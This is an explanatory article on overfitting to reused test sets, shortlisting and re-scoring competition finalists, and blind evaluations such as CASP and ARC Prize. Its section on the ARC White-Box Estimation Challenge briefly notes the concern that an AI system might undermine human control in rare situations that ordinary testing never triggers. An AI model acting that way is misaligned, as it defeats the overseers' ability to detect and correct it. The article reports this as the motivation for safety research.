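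**Having many classes makes overfitting harder.** A random guess among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so scoring it reveals little about the labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

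They also tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose, using an existing model with about 75% accuracy to narrow down the likely classes for each picture. Their best attack gained about 3 points in 5,000 submissions. The boosting attack would gain about 7 points on 50,000 two-class labels with the same number of submissions.

This helps to explain why ImageNet has lasted so long, but not the Kaggle results. Many of those contests used AUC, a score normally used for two-class problems, yet they also showed little overfitting. Arora and Zhang also question how well the theory applies to ImageNet, because the theory assumes an unnatural distribution of data.

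**Researchers respond only to clear gains.** Blum and Hardt suggested this explanation when they proposed the Ladder. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) develops a related idea by mathematically modelling analysts who are neither adversarial nor completely unaffected by earlier results. The limits on their overfitting fall between those for models fixed in advance and those for the worst case.

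There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Bertran and colleagues used AI agents in their experiment with yes-or-no feedback, so it does not show whether human researchers ignore small changes in the score. Arora and Zhang object that a theory about how much researchers remember is probably untestable, and that it does not help people spot overfitting when it happens.

**Published methods have short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang's own explanation starts from the fact that other researchers must be able to reproduce a method from its description. They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, and estimate how many bits of instructions that expert would need to rebuild a given model. Anything the model's designers learned from the test set has to fit into those instructions. If the instructions are short, they can describe only a few models, so the union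 bound gives a useful limit on overfitting.

For the image model ResNet-152, they counted between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and whether they assumed the expert already knew about AlexNet. The model's top five guesses missed the correct class for 4.49% of test pictures. The bound puts the true error at no more than 7.4% to 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

This rules out a collapse in accuracy on new pictures from the same population, but still allows an overestimate of 3 to 5 points. ResNet-152 beat another leading model, DenseNet-264, by only 0.8 points, which is too small a gap to establish which is better under this bound. On a test of 100 cases, even 426 bits would be too many for the bound to guarantee anything.

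These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring one to another.

### When reuse is dangerous

Reusing a test set is riskier when the leaders' scores are close, the set is small, its cases depend on one another, or someone attacks the leaderboard.

Close to 2,000 participants entered a tightly contested 2014 Kaggle competition to find signs of the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that Lubos Motl's team was first on the public leaderboard but fell to eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to improve its score. Its score peaked sharply at one setting on the public data, with no matching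 peak on the private data. The winner, Gabor Melis, credited his edge to careful nested cross-validation.

This happened even though the organisers had held back more than half a million collisions for testing. The top ten scores were so close that a slightly inflated score could move a team several places. The scoring rule probably made the problem worse, because it rewarded entrants for selecting a small group of collisions with very few false alarms, and so the score depended heavily on a small part of the data.

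A muscle-ultrasound contest that ended in November 2026 had a much smaller test set. Entrants measured a muscle's thickness and the angle and length of its fibre bundles in 309 images, 103 for the public leaderboard and 206 for the private one. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analysed his own entry, which came 69th out of 690 teams. He compared 65 pairs of submissions that differed by a single change, to see whether each change had the same effect on both sets of images.

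Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by 0.01 or more, 23 moved the private score in the same direction. Only 9 of 20 small corrections made late in the contest did so, about what chance would produce. The corrections the contestant kept in his main entry improved its public error score by 0.00921, from about 0.248 to 0.239, but made its private score worse by 0.00025.

The late tuning made the public score misleading but did almost no harm to the system itself. Overfitting from the late corrections explains only about a quarter of the gap between the entry's public score of 0.239 and its private score of 0.276, because most of that gap existed before the corrections were made.

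Kooklan had chosen most of these corrections because they improved the public score by 0.002 to 0.004, but by his estimate an effect needed to be about 0.011 to 0.017 to stand out from the noise. These gains disappeared, which fits the idea that people avoid overfitting if they respond only to clear gains.

Kooklan also made a simpler version of the entry to guard against overfitting. It applied one correction to all the lengths instead of a separate one for each type of scanner display. But he chose the size of that correction using the same 103 images, and this version did worse on the private set than his main entry.

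The small test set was even less informative because its images were not all independent. Kooklan inferred that 140 of the 309 images came from 28 recordings, five from each.

The reassuring Kaggle results come from ordinary entrants, so they are weak evidence that leaderboards can withstand deliberate attacks. Feldman and colleagues' 3-point gain on ImageNet would be enough to overtake many rivals, and the attacks on multi-task leaderboards described earlier put false winners in first place. A cap on submissions can make such attacks impractical. At five a day, the 5,000 submissions that Feldman and colleagues used would take almost three years, unless the attacker had several accounts.

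## Shortlisting by accuracy and re-scoring finalists on fresh data

A public leaderboard ranks entries only roughly, even when nobody attacks it. Many organisers therefore use it to choose a shortlist, usually the highest-scoring entries, and evaluate those more carefully. Re-scoring the finalists on fresh test cases removes the effects of earlier luck and overfitting from their scores, but a good entry that missed the shortlist remains excluded.

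### Why organisers shortlist

A careful evaluation takes too much computing time to run on every entry. In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest on the platform AIcrowd, teams could at first make 50 submissions a day. An entrant replying to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) reported that four submissions averaged 23 to 49 seconds per test case. If the cases run one after another, 100 take 38 to 82 minutes, and 1,000 would take 6 to 14 hours.

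The organisers of RecoGym, a contest in recommending products to simulated users, ran more than 100 simulations on only the most competitive entries to settle a very close race. Even so, the results came out late.

Experts' time is scarcer than computing time. Entrants in Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* write programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The platform scored these automatically from September to November 2026, and the organisers planned to review only the top submissions by hand. Reproducing results is also slow, and when Koleiev and colleagues audited the drug-discovery leaderboards, they tried to reproduce only the top three models on each.

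A shortlist also lets the organiser measure the finalists more precisely. Scoring 100 entries on 1,000 cases each takes 100,000 runs. With the same number of runs, the organiser could test ten finalists on 10,000 cases each, which would cut the standard error of an 80% accuracy score from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4.

### How much of a high score is real

Suppose the true accuracies of 100 entries have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each public score carries 1.3 points of noise, about what a test of 1,000 cases gives at 80% accuracy. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 1.3² = 2.69. Real differences between the entries supply only 1 of that 2.69, or 37%. If the true accuracies and the noise both follow bell curves, the same share of any entry's lead over the average is real, on average:

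expected true lead = measured lead × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and σ is that of the noise. A team that scores 3 points above average should therefore be only 3/2.69 ≈ 1.1 points better than average. There is an 8% chance that it is no better than average.

The top ten of these 100 entries would score about 2.9 points above average on the public leaderboard, but their true lead would average only 1.1 points. On fresh data, their scores should fall by about 1.8 points on average, even if nobody tuned anything to the public cases. Organisers should not treat such a fall as evidence of misconduct.

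Noise can also keep the best entry off the shortlist. An entry needs a public score about 2.1 points above average to reach the top ten. The best of 100 entries has a true score about 2.5 points above average, so a little bad luck can exclude it, which happens about 38% of the time.

Test-set tuning makes this worse. Suppose 20 of the 100 teams tune on the public cases and gain 2 points each. A simple search usually gains less, but entrants who adjust their submissions after each score can gain more.

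A tuned entry of average quality now has the same expected public score as an honest entry that is truly 2 points better, so each is equally likely to rank above the other. The score needed for the top ten rises from about 2.1 to about 2.8 points above the honest average, so an honest team that scored 2.5 points above average no longer makes the list. The 20 tuned entries take about six of the ten places.

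The table shows roughly how often the best entry makes the list, assuming that its own team did not tune on the public cases.

| Places on the list | Nobody tunes on the public cases | 20 teams gain 2 points by tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 24% |
| 10 | 62% | 43% |
| 20 | 80% | 67% |
| 30 | 89% | 81% |

With tuning, the organiser needs a shortlist of about 30 to give the best entry the same chance of being included as a shortlist of 20 would give it without tuning. The right length depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between entries. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 1, about 94% of a measured lead would be real, and a short list would be enough.

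An organiser who already has a private score for every entry can shortlist by that score. This removes the advantage of tuning on the public cases, though the private scores still contain ordinary noise.

The organiser still needs fresh cases to rank the finalists, because many of their earlier scores were too high. If the organiser averaged the old scores into the final result, tuned entries would keep part of their false lead. On 10,000 fresh cases, an honest finalist that is truly 1 point more accurate than a tuned one would rank higher about 96% of the time, assuming independent errors.

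### Which of a team's submissions counts

Most teams make many submissions, so the rules must specify which ones count in the final ranking. The strictest rule allows only one final submission, as in the fetal-ultrasound challenge ACOUSLIC-AI, where each team could make ten submissions during development but only one in the final phase, according to the announcement *Final Test Phase postponed by one week*. Other contests count two submissions that the team chooses, the one with the best public score, or the one with the best private score.

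The table shows how much each rule inflates the final score on average if all of a team's submissions have a true accuracy of 80% and there are 1,000 private cases, separate from the public ones.

| Submission that counts | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One named in advance | 0 points | 0 points |
| Best public score | 0 points | 0 points |
| Better of two named in advance | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
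| Best private score among 50 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Best private score among 200 | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |

Choosing a team's entry by public score favours a submission that was lucky on the public cases. That luck does not carry over to the private cases, so the final score is fair, but the team may have entered one of its weaker systems. Choosing by private score brings back the selection bias that the private cases were meant to remove, because the same cases are used both to choose the entry and to score it.

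In the AIcrowd forum thread *Submission rules*, staff of an earlier contest explained that a team's best score across all its submissions would count. An entrant replied that a team with 200 submissions needed only one to get lucky, and that "Each submission is basically a lottery ticket." Under that rule, teams benefit from submitting models that differ as much as possible while still scoring fairly well.

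The same contest also had a problem with its final score, which covered all 1,473 test samples, including the 60% that entrants had already seen scores for. A team that gained 2 points on those samples by tuning would keep 1.2 points in the final score. Another entrant suggested shuffling the test set and rerunning the submissions, but this would only have changed which of the same samples were public.

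An entrant in a DrivenData competition with the same rule asked for a fixed number of choices instead, to discourage people from resubmitting the same system with a new random seed. A staff member replied that teams could make only three submissions a day, which still allows about 180 over two months.

The case for counting a team's best private score is that public scores can lead the team to enter the wrong system. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a Kaggle contest in which 4,355 teams trained a language model to solve nine kinds of puzzle, and lists the scores of seven of Patel's submissions. The submission with the best public score (0.856), a model included for reference, had the second-lowest private score of the seven (0.832). The best private score (0.860) came from a submission that ranked fourth of the seven by public score (0.844).

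Patel's final private score would have been 0.832 if only the submission with the best public score had counted, 0.852 if the top two by public score had been entered and the higher private score kept, and 0.860 if the best private score of all the submissions had counted.

The evidence is thin for Patel's conclusion that selecting by public score would have discarded a stronger model. Every score in the list is a multiple of 0.004, which suggests that each part of the test had about 250 problems. The standard error of each score would then be about 2.3 percentage points, and the difference between 0.860 and 0.852 would be two problems. The 0.860 is also the highest of seven private scores, so luck has probably inflated it.

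The weakest of the seven submissions came last on both leaderboards, with 0.768. Among the other six, public and private scores had almost no correlation. A test of this size can identify a poor submission, but not the best of several good ones. Allowing two choices is a reasonable compromise, since it lets a team hedge against a bad guess and adds little bias.

### The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

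The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety and is unrelated to ARC Prize, organised this contest with AIcrowd. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations, but running the system on many inputs may never trigger that behaviour. ARC is therefore looking for methods that work out what a network will do from its weights, the numbers that define it.

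The contest starts with an easier problem that uses small networks with random weights. An entry receives the weights and must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer for inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. No formula gives the exact answer, so AIcrowd calculates a reference value by running each network on a huge number of inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), this takes about 15,000 times as much computing as an entry may use.

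For each network, the score is the mean squared error of the estimates multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1. Lower scores are better. An entry that uses half its budget has its error halved, and one that uses 10% or less has its error divided by ten. The final score is the average over all the networks.

In Phase 1, which ran from June 18 to August 10, AIcrowd scored every submission on 50 public and 50 private networks, but only the public ones counted for the leaderboard. The private ones let the organisers check for overfitting, as AIcrowd explained in a forum answer (*Phase 1 final evaluation question*, 2026) to an entrant who had noticed a submission behaving differently on the two sets.

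Some teams tailored their entries to the 50 public networks, even to the networks' names and ID numbers. AIcrowd allowed this but warned that it was unlikely to help with the prizes, which depend entirely on a later re-run. For the re-run, AIcrowd generates new networks from random seeds it has not used in either phase. These come from the same population as the old networks, so a worse score on them cannot be due to a harder population. Recht and colleagues did not have this advantage when they collected new pictures for ImageNet.

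Every eligible team takes part in the re-run, so a rival with an inflated public score cannot push an honest team off the list. Instead, each team shortlists its own work. Teams had until August 11, a day after Phase 1 closed, to select up to two submissions. In *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026), AIcrowd told them to choose the submissions they believed would generalise rather than those with the best public scores. If a team selected nothing, AIcrowd entered its two best submissions by public score, which could be its most overfitted.

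A team could also nominate a submission that the automatic checks had rejected, and the organisers would review it individually. The original rules on the AIcrowd challenge page had allowed each team only one final submission, chosen before the end of Phase 2.

### How many fresh networks are enough

AIcrowd said it would set the size of the new test once it knew which submissions were eligible. It planned to use statistical analysis to choose a size large enough to separate close finishers.

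Suppose the difference between two entries' scores has a standard deviation of *d* from one network to the next. On *m* networks, the standard error of the average difference is *d*/√*m*. For a true gap of *g* to equal at least two standard errors, the organiser needs

*m* ≥ (2*d*/*g*)²

Running both entries on the same networks keeps *d* low, because a difficult network tends to raise both entries' errors. The organiser still needs four times as many networks to detect a gap half as large.

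Entrants' measurements suggest that 50 networks are too few to separate close finalists. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a summary of the methods that entrants published on the forum, reports that a correction to Team Puffi's method reduced its error by 17.6% on 50 networks. The 95% interval ran from 7.8% to 26.3%, or about 9 points either way.

If differences between rival entries are about as noisy, the organisers would need roughly 100 networks to detect a gap of 6.5% and about 1,070 to detect a gap of 2%. Team Puffi's best entry and that of another entrant, kaileh57, were 6.5% apart on the public leaderboard.

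The organisers also promise on the challenge page to add more private networks when a finish is statistically close. This is sensible for a test that can generate its own cases, but they should decide beforehand how many to add. If they kept adding networks until one entry was two standard errors ahead, chance would eventually produce a winner even between two equally good entries.

### Changes of rules and the outcome

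The ranking also depends on how a program called flopscope counts each entry's arithmetic operations. During Phase 1, AIcrowd changed how much some operations added to the count, because many submissions used methods that did more computation than flopscope counted. It then re-scored the affected submissions, since teams would otherwise have selected their final entries using outdated scores. For Phase 2, AIcrowd planned to correct newly reported errors and re-score the affected submissions before letting teams select their final entries.

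AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a cut in the submission limit from 50 to 10 a day. A team could make about 610 submissions between August 18 and October 17, down from a possible 2,700 in Phase 1. The new rules also required entries to do all their computing through flopscope. In Phase 1 they could use other software, but its running time counted against them.

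The prospect of a re-run influenced how some entrants worked. jamesrahenry describes one design as "private-safe". Its builder avoided anything that depended on recognising a public network, and limited sampling so that the entry would stay within budget even on an unusually compute-heavy network. The entrant kaileh57 kept a cautious setting after more aggressive ones, which had looked better during development, did worse on 24 fresh networks. Any entrant could run this kind of check, because AIcrowd had released 1,000 practice networks and entrants could generate more.

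Before the Phase 1 results came out, AIcrowd re-scored the public leaderboard. The two leading entries, whose errors were far lower than the published methods could explain, disappeared from it, while almost all other scores stayed the same. The private re-run was still in progress when Phase 2 opened. An entrant's forum post gives November 15 as the date for announcing the winners, but AIcrowd does not appear to have published a final ranking for either phase by early December, so it is too early to say how much the fresh networks changed the order.

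### Shortlisting for something other than accuracy

Re-scoring the finalists on fresh networks corrects for luck and for tuning to particular cases, but it still uses the same measure. If that measure only roughly matches what the organiser wants, the most useful entry may score too low to make the shortlist.

ARC faced this problem with a separate $10,000 prize in Phase 1 for the best algorithmic contribution. It hoped for methods based on reasoning from the weights, but the best-performing entries mostly relied on sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) says ARC would review roughly the top ten submissions for this prize, and possibly more. Team Puffi submitted an estimator that jamesrahenry considers a structural advance in reasoning from the weights, but it scored about 18 times worse than the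 team's best sampling entry and would have missed a strict top-ten cutoff.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly so that methods of this kind, which they want to encourage, could compete. They could instead have kept the task unchanged and reserved some places on the shortlist for promising entries with lower scores.

The Clarity Challenge, a contest in hearing-aid processing, reserves such places. Entrants build systems that make speech easier to understand against background noise. The main test of a system is whether people with hearing loss can follow the speech, but listening tests are slow and the panel can judge only a limited number of systems. Clarity Challenge's *Rules* therefore set out a quick first stage and a slower second one.

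In the first stage, the organisers rank every entry by its average score on MBSTOI, a formula that predicts speech intelligibility from the sound reaching both ears. In the second, a panel of listeners evaluates the top *N* entries and *M* others that use "contrasting and promising approaches", though the rules don't specify *N* or *M*.

The extra places are there because a list based only on MBSTOI would favour systems that raise their score by exploiting quirks of the formula without making speech any clearer. Listeners can expose such systems, but a larger set of recordings would not, because the formula would overrate them on the new recordings too. The top of the ranking may also consist of near-copies of one method, and the panel would then spend most of its time on systems that sound much the same.

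The drawback is that the rules do not define "promising", so the organisers have to use their judgement. An entry that narrowly misses the top *N* can lose its chance to a lower-scoring one that they find more interesting. Random selection among the remaining entries would be harder to dispute, but it would probably waste some of the panel's time on poor systems.

Clarity also allows at most two entries from the same entrant to go to the panel, and the second only if the organisers judge that it processes the sound in a significantly different way. An entrant may build one system for MBSTOI and another for human listeners, but must submit both for MBSTOI scoring and state which is which. If only one can go forward, the organisers assume that the entrant would prefer to send the one built for listeners.

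## Blind evaluation: keeping labels, inputs or whole questions from entrants

Fresh test cases make a ranking fair only if entrants have not adapted to them. In a blind evaluation, entrants cannot see the answers, and sometimes the questions, until they have finalised their systems. An organiser can hide only the labels, hide the inputs too, or also withhold the scores until the deadline. Some organisers ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Hiding more leaves fewer ways to cheat but gives honest entrants less help in finding their mistakes.

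### Hiding the labels

In many contests, entrants receive the test inputs while the organiser keeps the labels. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), the image-recognition contest PASCAL VOC set this pattern for computer vision. Its organisers released unlabelled test images, collected predictions until a deadline and then published the labels.

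Withholding the labels stops entrants from training on the official answers, but they can still make their own. Someone looking at a satellite picture can often tell that a building has collapsed, and can write that label into the prediction file or train a model on it. Cioppa and colleagues therefore rate the risk of deliberate gaming as medium, compared with very low when entrants never receive the test data. Entrants can also use pseudo-labelling, which means training a model on its own predictions for the test inputs.

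Sometimes the inputs reveal the labels. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* describes a Kaggle contest to detect artificial signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of class without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could predict the labels from the timestamps.

### Hiding the inputs

Code competitions can hide the test inputs as well as the labels. DrivenData's *Code submission format* describes how this works in a contest to score audio clips for early literacy screening. Entrants upload a program with its trained weights, and DrivenData runs it in a container (an isolated software environment) with no network access. Full runs produce no logs, so a program can't use them to copy out test data. For debugging, entrants can run their program on eight training clips with logging turned on.

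Entrants who cannot hear the test clips cannot label them by hand, but their programs still receive all the clips together and could adapt to them. DrivenData forbids this in its rules. A program must process each clip independently, and retraining it with different test data, or none, should produce the same weights. The container does not enforce these rules, so someone has to read the code to check compliance.

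Information about the test can also leak in other ways. Before one Kaggle contest on earthquake prediction, a research paper had described the test data, including summary statistics and a graph, and a few teams found the paper and used it. Entrants can also learn about the labels from any scores the organiser reports.

### Hiding the scores

Some organisers report no test scores until the deadline. Yang, an entrant in a challenge on the research platform Synapse, asked whether teams could submit and get results daily. The organisers replied that they would give no feedback on accuracy, so that there would be "no chance of overfitting". Yang also asked whether a team's highest result would count, a rule that would still leave some selection bias.

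Teams can also get around a submission limit by using several accounts. ToothFairy2, a contest to outline structures in dental scans, counted only each team's latest submission. Its organisers, quoted by Cioppa and colleagues, later found accounts with identical scores across many classes and test cases. Independently trained models would be unlikely to produce such matches, so the organisers removed the duplicates.

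Withholding scores can annoy entrants who are used to leaderboards. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs contests in diagnosing skin lesions from images. In the ISIC forum thread *Why is it mandatory to upload a PDF file during submission?*, an entrant objected to having to describe an approach before seeing its test results. The organisers replied that teams would get no test feedback, only a validation score to help them find bugs in their submission files, and that fitting to this score could make their test results worse.

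The entrant replied that this procedure had "no scientific merit" and that neither Kaggle nor CodaLab, another contest platform, worked that way. The entrant objected that a team with five approaches would have to write five papers and submit five files blindly. ISIC said that one document could cover everything, that each team could make at most three submissions, and that it expected teams to compare their approaches using methods such as cross-validation. It wanted the documents because scores alone do not explain why one approach beats another.

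ISIC has the better argument, because a team can compare five approaches on its own data without test scores. Cross-validation cannot reveal a difference between the training and test images, so a team might enter a system that fails because of a problem the team could have fixed. But a clinic adopting the system would not know about such a difference in advance either.

PI-CAI, a contest in detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans, separates tuning from testing. Its *Statistics* lists 808 tuning and 46 testing submissions in the open development phase. The closed testing phase had 17 submissions for tuning and 23 for the final ranking. If all the submissions were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 808 would score about 3.2 standard errors above its true performance by chance, and the best of 23 about 1.9. The separation reduces this inflation, but it probably helps more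 by preventing teams from revising their systems hundreds of times in response to final-ranking scores.

Cioppa and colleagues recommend keeping the leaderboard private during a contest because strong early entries may discourage newcomers.

### ARC Prize's private tasks

The private set for ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's visual puzzles, had only 100 tasks, unchanged since 2019. All four contests on the benchmark used them for their running leaderboards. By 2024, participants had received about 10,000 scores, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), which acknowledges that this feedback created a significant risk of overfitting.

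The organisers did not show that overfitting had happened. Random answers to these puzzles almost never score, so the boosting attack would not work in its usual form. But entrants could still keep any program change that happened to solve one more of the 100 tasks.

For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the organisers used semi-private tasks for the running leaderboard and separate private tasks for the final scores. *ARC Prize 2024* had said that such a split "eliminates the risk" of overfitting to the private set. That is true for a single contest, but if the organisers reuse the private tasks in later contests, entrants can still learn from the previous year's final scores, though these give far less feedback than a running leaderboard.

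Researchers outside the contest often report only public results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that scores dropped 10–20% from public to private sets, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both. Such a drop could come from tuning, training on the public answers, or a difference in difficulty between the sets.

### Asking questions that nobody can answer yet

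An organiser can also collect the answers after entrants have made their predictions. In CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize freeze the submitted programs for three months, then test them on software problems that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub in the meantime. In the RNA contest that *Ribonanza* describes, the organisers reserved a million sequences for the final ranking but had laboratory data for only 20,000 of them at the start.

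If the answer does not exist yet, no model can have trained on it and no entrant can look it up. Hand-labelling is no longer cheating, because a person who guesses the answer is making a prediction like everyone else. The main danger is that the answer becomes known before the deadline.

### CASP

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run blind tests every two years since 1994. Entrants are given a protein's sequence of amino acids and predict the three-dimensional shape it folds into. Before CASP, researchers typically tested their methods on structures that laboratories had already published. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, even careful researchers risked biasing their predictions towards the known results.

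A CASP round works as follows:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they are about to solve or publish.
2. The organisers release the sequences, usually one or two a day for expert groups.
3. Each group submits up to five models per target. CASP's *Questions and Answers* gives expert groups about two weeks, and automatic servers usually 72 hours for the targets that only they receive.
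4. The laboratories deliver their measured structures.
5. Independent assessors compare the models with the measurements, and CASP publishes all the predictions and results.

The laboratories have to keep their results secret until the modelling phase ends. CASP bars them from disclosing the results in papers, preprints or conference material, or releasing them in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. Assessors may not compete in the parts they assess, and they give no recognition to groups that do not describe their methods, according to CASP (2026). The design still depends on trust, because a laboratory could pass its structure to a friendly group.

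CASP provided the evidence that AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's deep-learning program, had largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. In the 2020 round, the median agreement between the best models and the measured structures passed 90 on a 100-point scale. Because entrants had not seen the measured structures, memorisation could not explain the high scores, as it could have if the structures had already been published.

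Blind results can contradict optimistic claims. In CASP's 2024 round, 110 groups sent in over 128,000 submissions for 101 targets. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all RNA models were poor when no related structure was available to copy from. The best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones, although CASP notes that some people had claimed deep learning had solved the problem.

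In the 2026 round, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including overall accuracy on single proteins, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by Mao and Yang (2026) for the news agency Xinhua. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising model.

CASP's targets are not a random sample of proteins. For 2026, the organisers told laboratories that a structure was probably unsuitable if AlphaFold3, AlphaFold2's successor, could already model it well: "If it struggles, we want it." This helps to find where methods fail. But if laboratories choose targets because AlphaFold3 does badly on them, AlphaFold3 will tend to score below an equally good rival that makes different mistakes. The scores would also understate how well the programs do on ordinary proteins.

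### A sealed contest with later answers

A 2025 Kaggle contest to predict RNA structures hid the inputs from entrants and used answers that became public only after the deadline. More than 1,700 teams submitted programs, which Kaggle ran on unreleased structures (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025, *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*). After seven weeks, the organisers removed from the public leaderboard every target they expected a laboratory to publish before the deadline.

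The final test used 20 new targets whose sequences and structures were released after entries had closed. Ten of them also went to Vfold, a leading team of human experts. The table compares Vfold with the top three Kaggle teams on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.45 means the overall fold is right.

| Targets | john | odat | Eigen | Vfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard at the deadline | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.615 | 0.461 |
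| Ten later targets | 0.491 | 0.418 | 0.425 | 0.507 |

The Kaggle teams' large lead over Vfold disappeared on the new targets. Unlike Vfold, they had been able to use public scores to improve their programs. For some public targets, they had also worked nearly a year later than Vfold, when more related structures were available. The same three teams led the other Kaggle entrants on both the public leaderboard and the full set of 20 later targets. Fregonara and colleagues similarly found that rankings hold up better when all the competitors have had the same chance to tune.

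Lee and colleagues warn that ten targets give little statistical power. Most of the differences between Vfold and the three Kaggle teams were not statistically significant, so the contest shows that they performed roughly equally and does not establish that the experts were better.

### Blind tests in drug discovery

The 2024 CASP round included 228 unpublished complexes from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia, each showing how a drug-like molecule sits in a protein. The organisers ran AlphaFold3 as a control, and it beat every participating group. Its median error was just over one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), and Kryshtafovych and colleagues judge about half of its results accurate enough for a chemist to use when choosing what to make next.

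Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were much worse. Kendall's τ, which measured their agreement with the laboratory ranking, was 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the measured structures in a second round did not help.

Test questions can closely resemble public data even when their answers are hidden. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and the Protein Data Bank already held fragments similar to many of the molecules. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the set relatively easy and cite a study in which such methods did much worse on novel complexes.

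The ASAP Discovery research consortium ran another blind challenge on proteins from two coronaviruses, SARS-CoV-2 and MERS-CoV. *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning and Classical Modeling Approaches* lists its three parts: predicting how molecules sit in the protein, how strongly they inhibit it, and how the body handles them. *TEMPL* describes an entry in the first part, which involved about 200 molecules. The entry predicted the positions of 51% of molecules to within two ångströms on the interim leaderboard, but only 34% on the final one.

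The entrants mainly blame that drop on their choice of reference molecules for MERS-CoV, though it looks like overfitting. After the challenge, they added reference molecules from SARS-CoV-2 and reached 75.4% on the test data. They compared settings on those same data, so selection may have inflated the new figure slightly. But selection cannot explain most of the gain, because using only MERS-CoV references again cut the success rate on that virus from 67.0% to 16.5%.

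### The argument for competitions as the gold standard

D. Sculley and ten colleagues from Kaggle argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that competitions are the most rigorous way to evaluate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Older evaluations drew training and test cases from the same population, but people now want to know whether a model can handle tasks unlike any in its training data. That is hard to test when models train on much of the internet. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues tried had learned the standard Kaggle test datasets in detail.

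They therefore propose a strict rule of thumb that treats a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. A provider may promise not to store the questions, but evaluators have to trust it to keep that promise and everyone who handles the data to follow it without error. By this rule, ARC Prize's semi-private tasks have leaked, because they have passed through commercial services.

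If the rule is right, a published benchmark cannot stay both reproducible and free of leaks. Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility. A competition can test thousands of systems at once on the same new task, and a platform can run the entries without a network connection. Afterwards the organisers write a new task. An international team of mathematicians, for example, wrote fresh problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

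The rule is best treated as a precaution, since a provider that receives a question does not automatically receive the answer and may never train on either. Applied strictly, it also excludes commercial models that run only on their owners' servers, unless evaluators use each test once and then discard it.

Competitions also have leaks, and Sculley and colleagues describe several such accidents on their own platform. They write that each competition has "more ways to go wrong than to go right", but argue that thousands of entrants find such faults quickly. Their experience is a good reason to take leaks seriously. However, they have an interest in the conclusion, and they do not compare competitions with other evaluations on how well they predict systems' later performance.

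### Checking, trusting and paying for a hidden test

Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for flaws. *ARC Prize 2024* acknowledged that entrants in 2020 had between them solved 49% of the private tasks, all by variations on brute-force search, although the best single entry solved only 20%. The organisers concluded that much of the set was a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence, but other researchers could not inspect the tasks and judge for themselves.

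An organiser can provide some reassurance that the questions are sound without revealing them. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, so none is impossible. An organiser can also publish part of the test. The FACTS Grounding benchmark releases half of its questions, which lets outsiders check their quality. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it.

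Releasing everything afterwards allows a fuller check. Even the laboratories' answers at CASP can sometimes be improved: in 2024, an assessor used the predicted models to suggest possible improvements to three measured structures. Cioppa and colleagues recommend a similar "sealed exam" for their own field, in which an independent party keeps the tasks secret, runs all the frozen systems in the same way, and then publishes the tasks and the scoring code.

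Organisers may keep a test secret permanently when a government agency is using it to choose a supplier. This protects the questions for later use, but only the organisation holding them can audit the result. Losing bidders then have to trust that it labelled the cases correctly and gave nobody early access.

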